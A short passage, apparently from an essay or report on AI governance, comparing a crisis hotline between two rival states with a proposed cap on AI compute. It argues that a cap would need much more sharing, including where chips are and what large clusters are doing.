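Of these arrangements, only the hotline involves both states that a cap would need. It limits neither, and its value depends on whether each government chooses to report a serious failure to its main rival. A cap would require both to share far more, including where their chips are and what each large cluster is doing.
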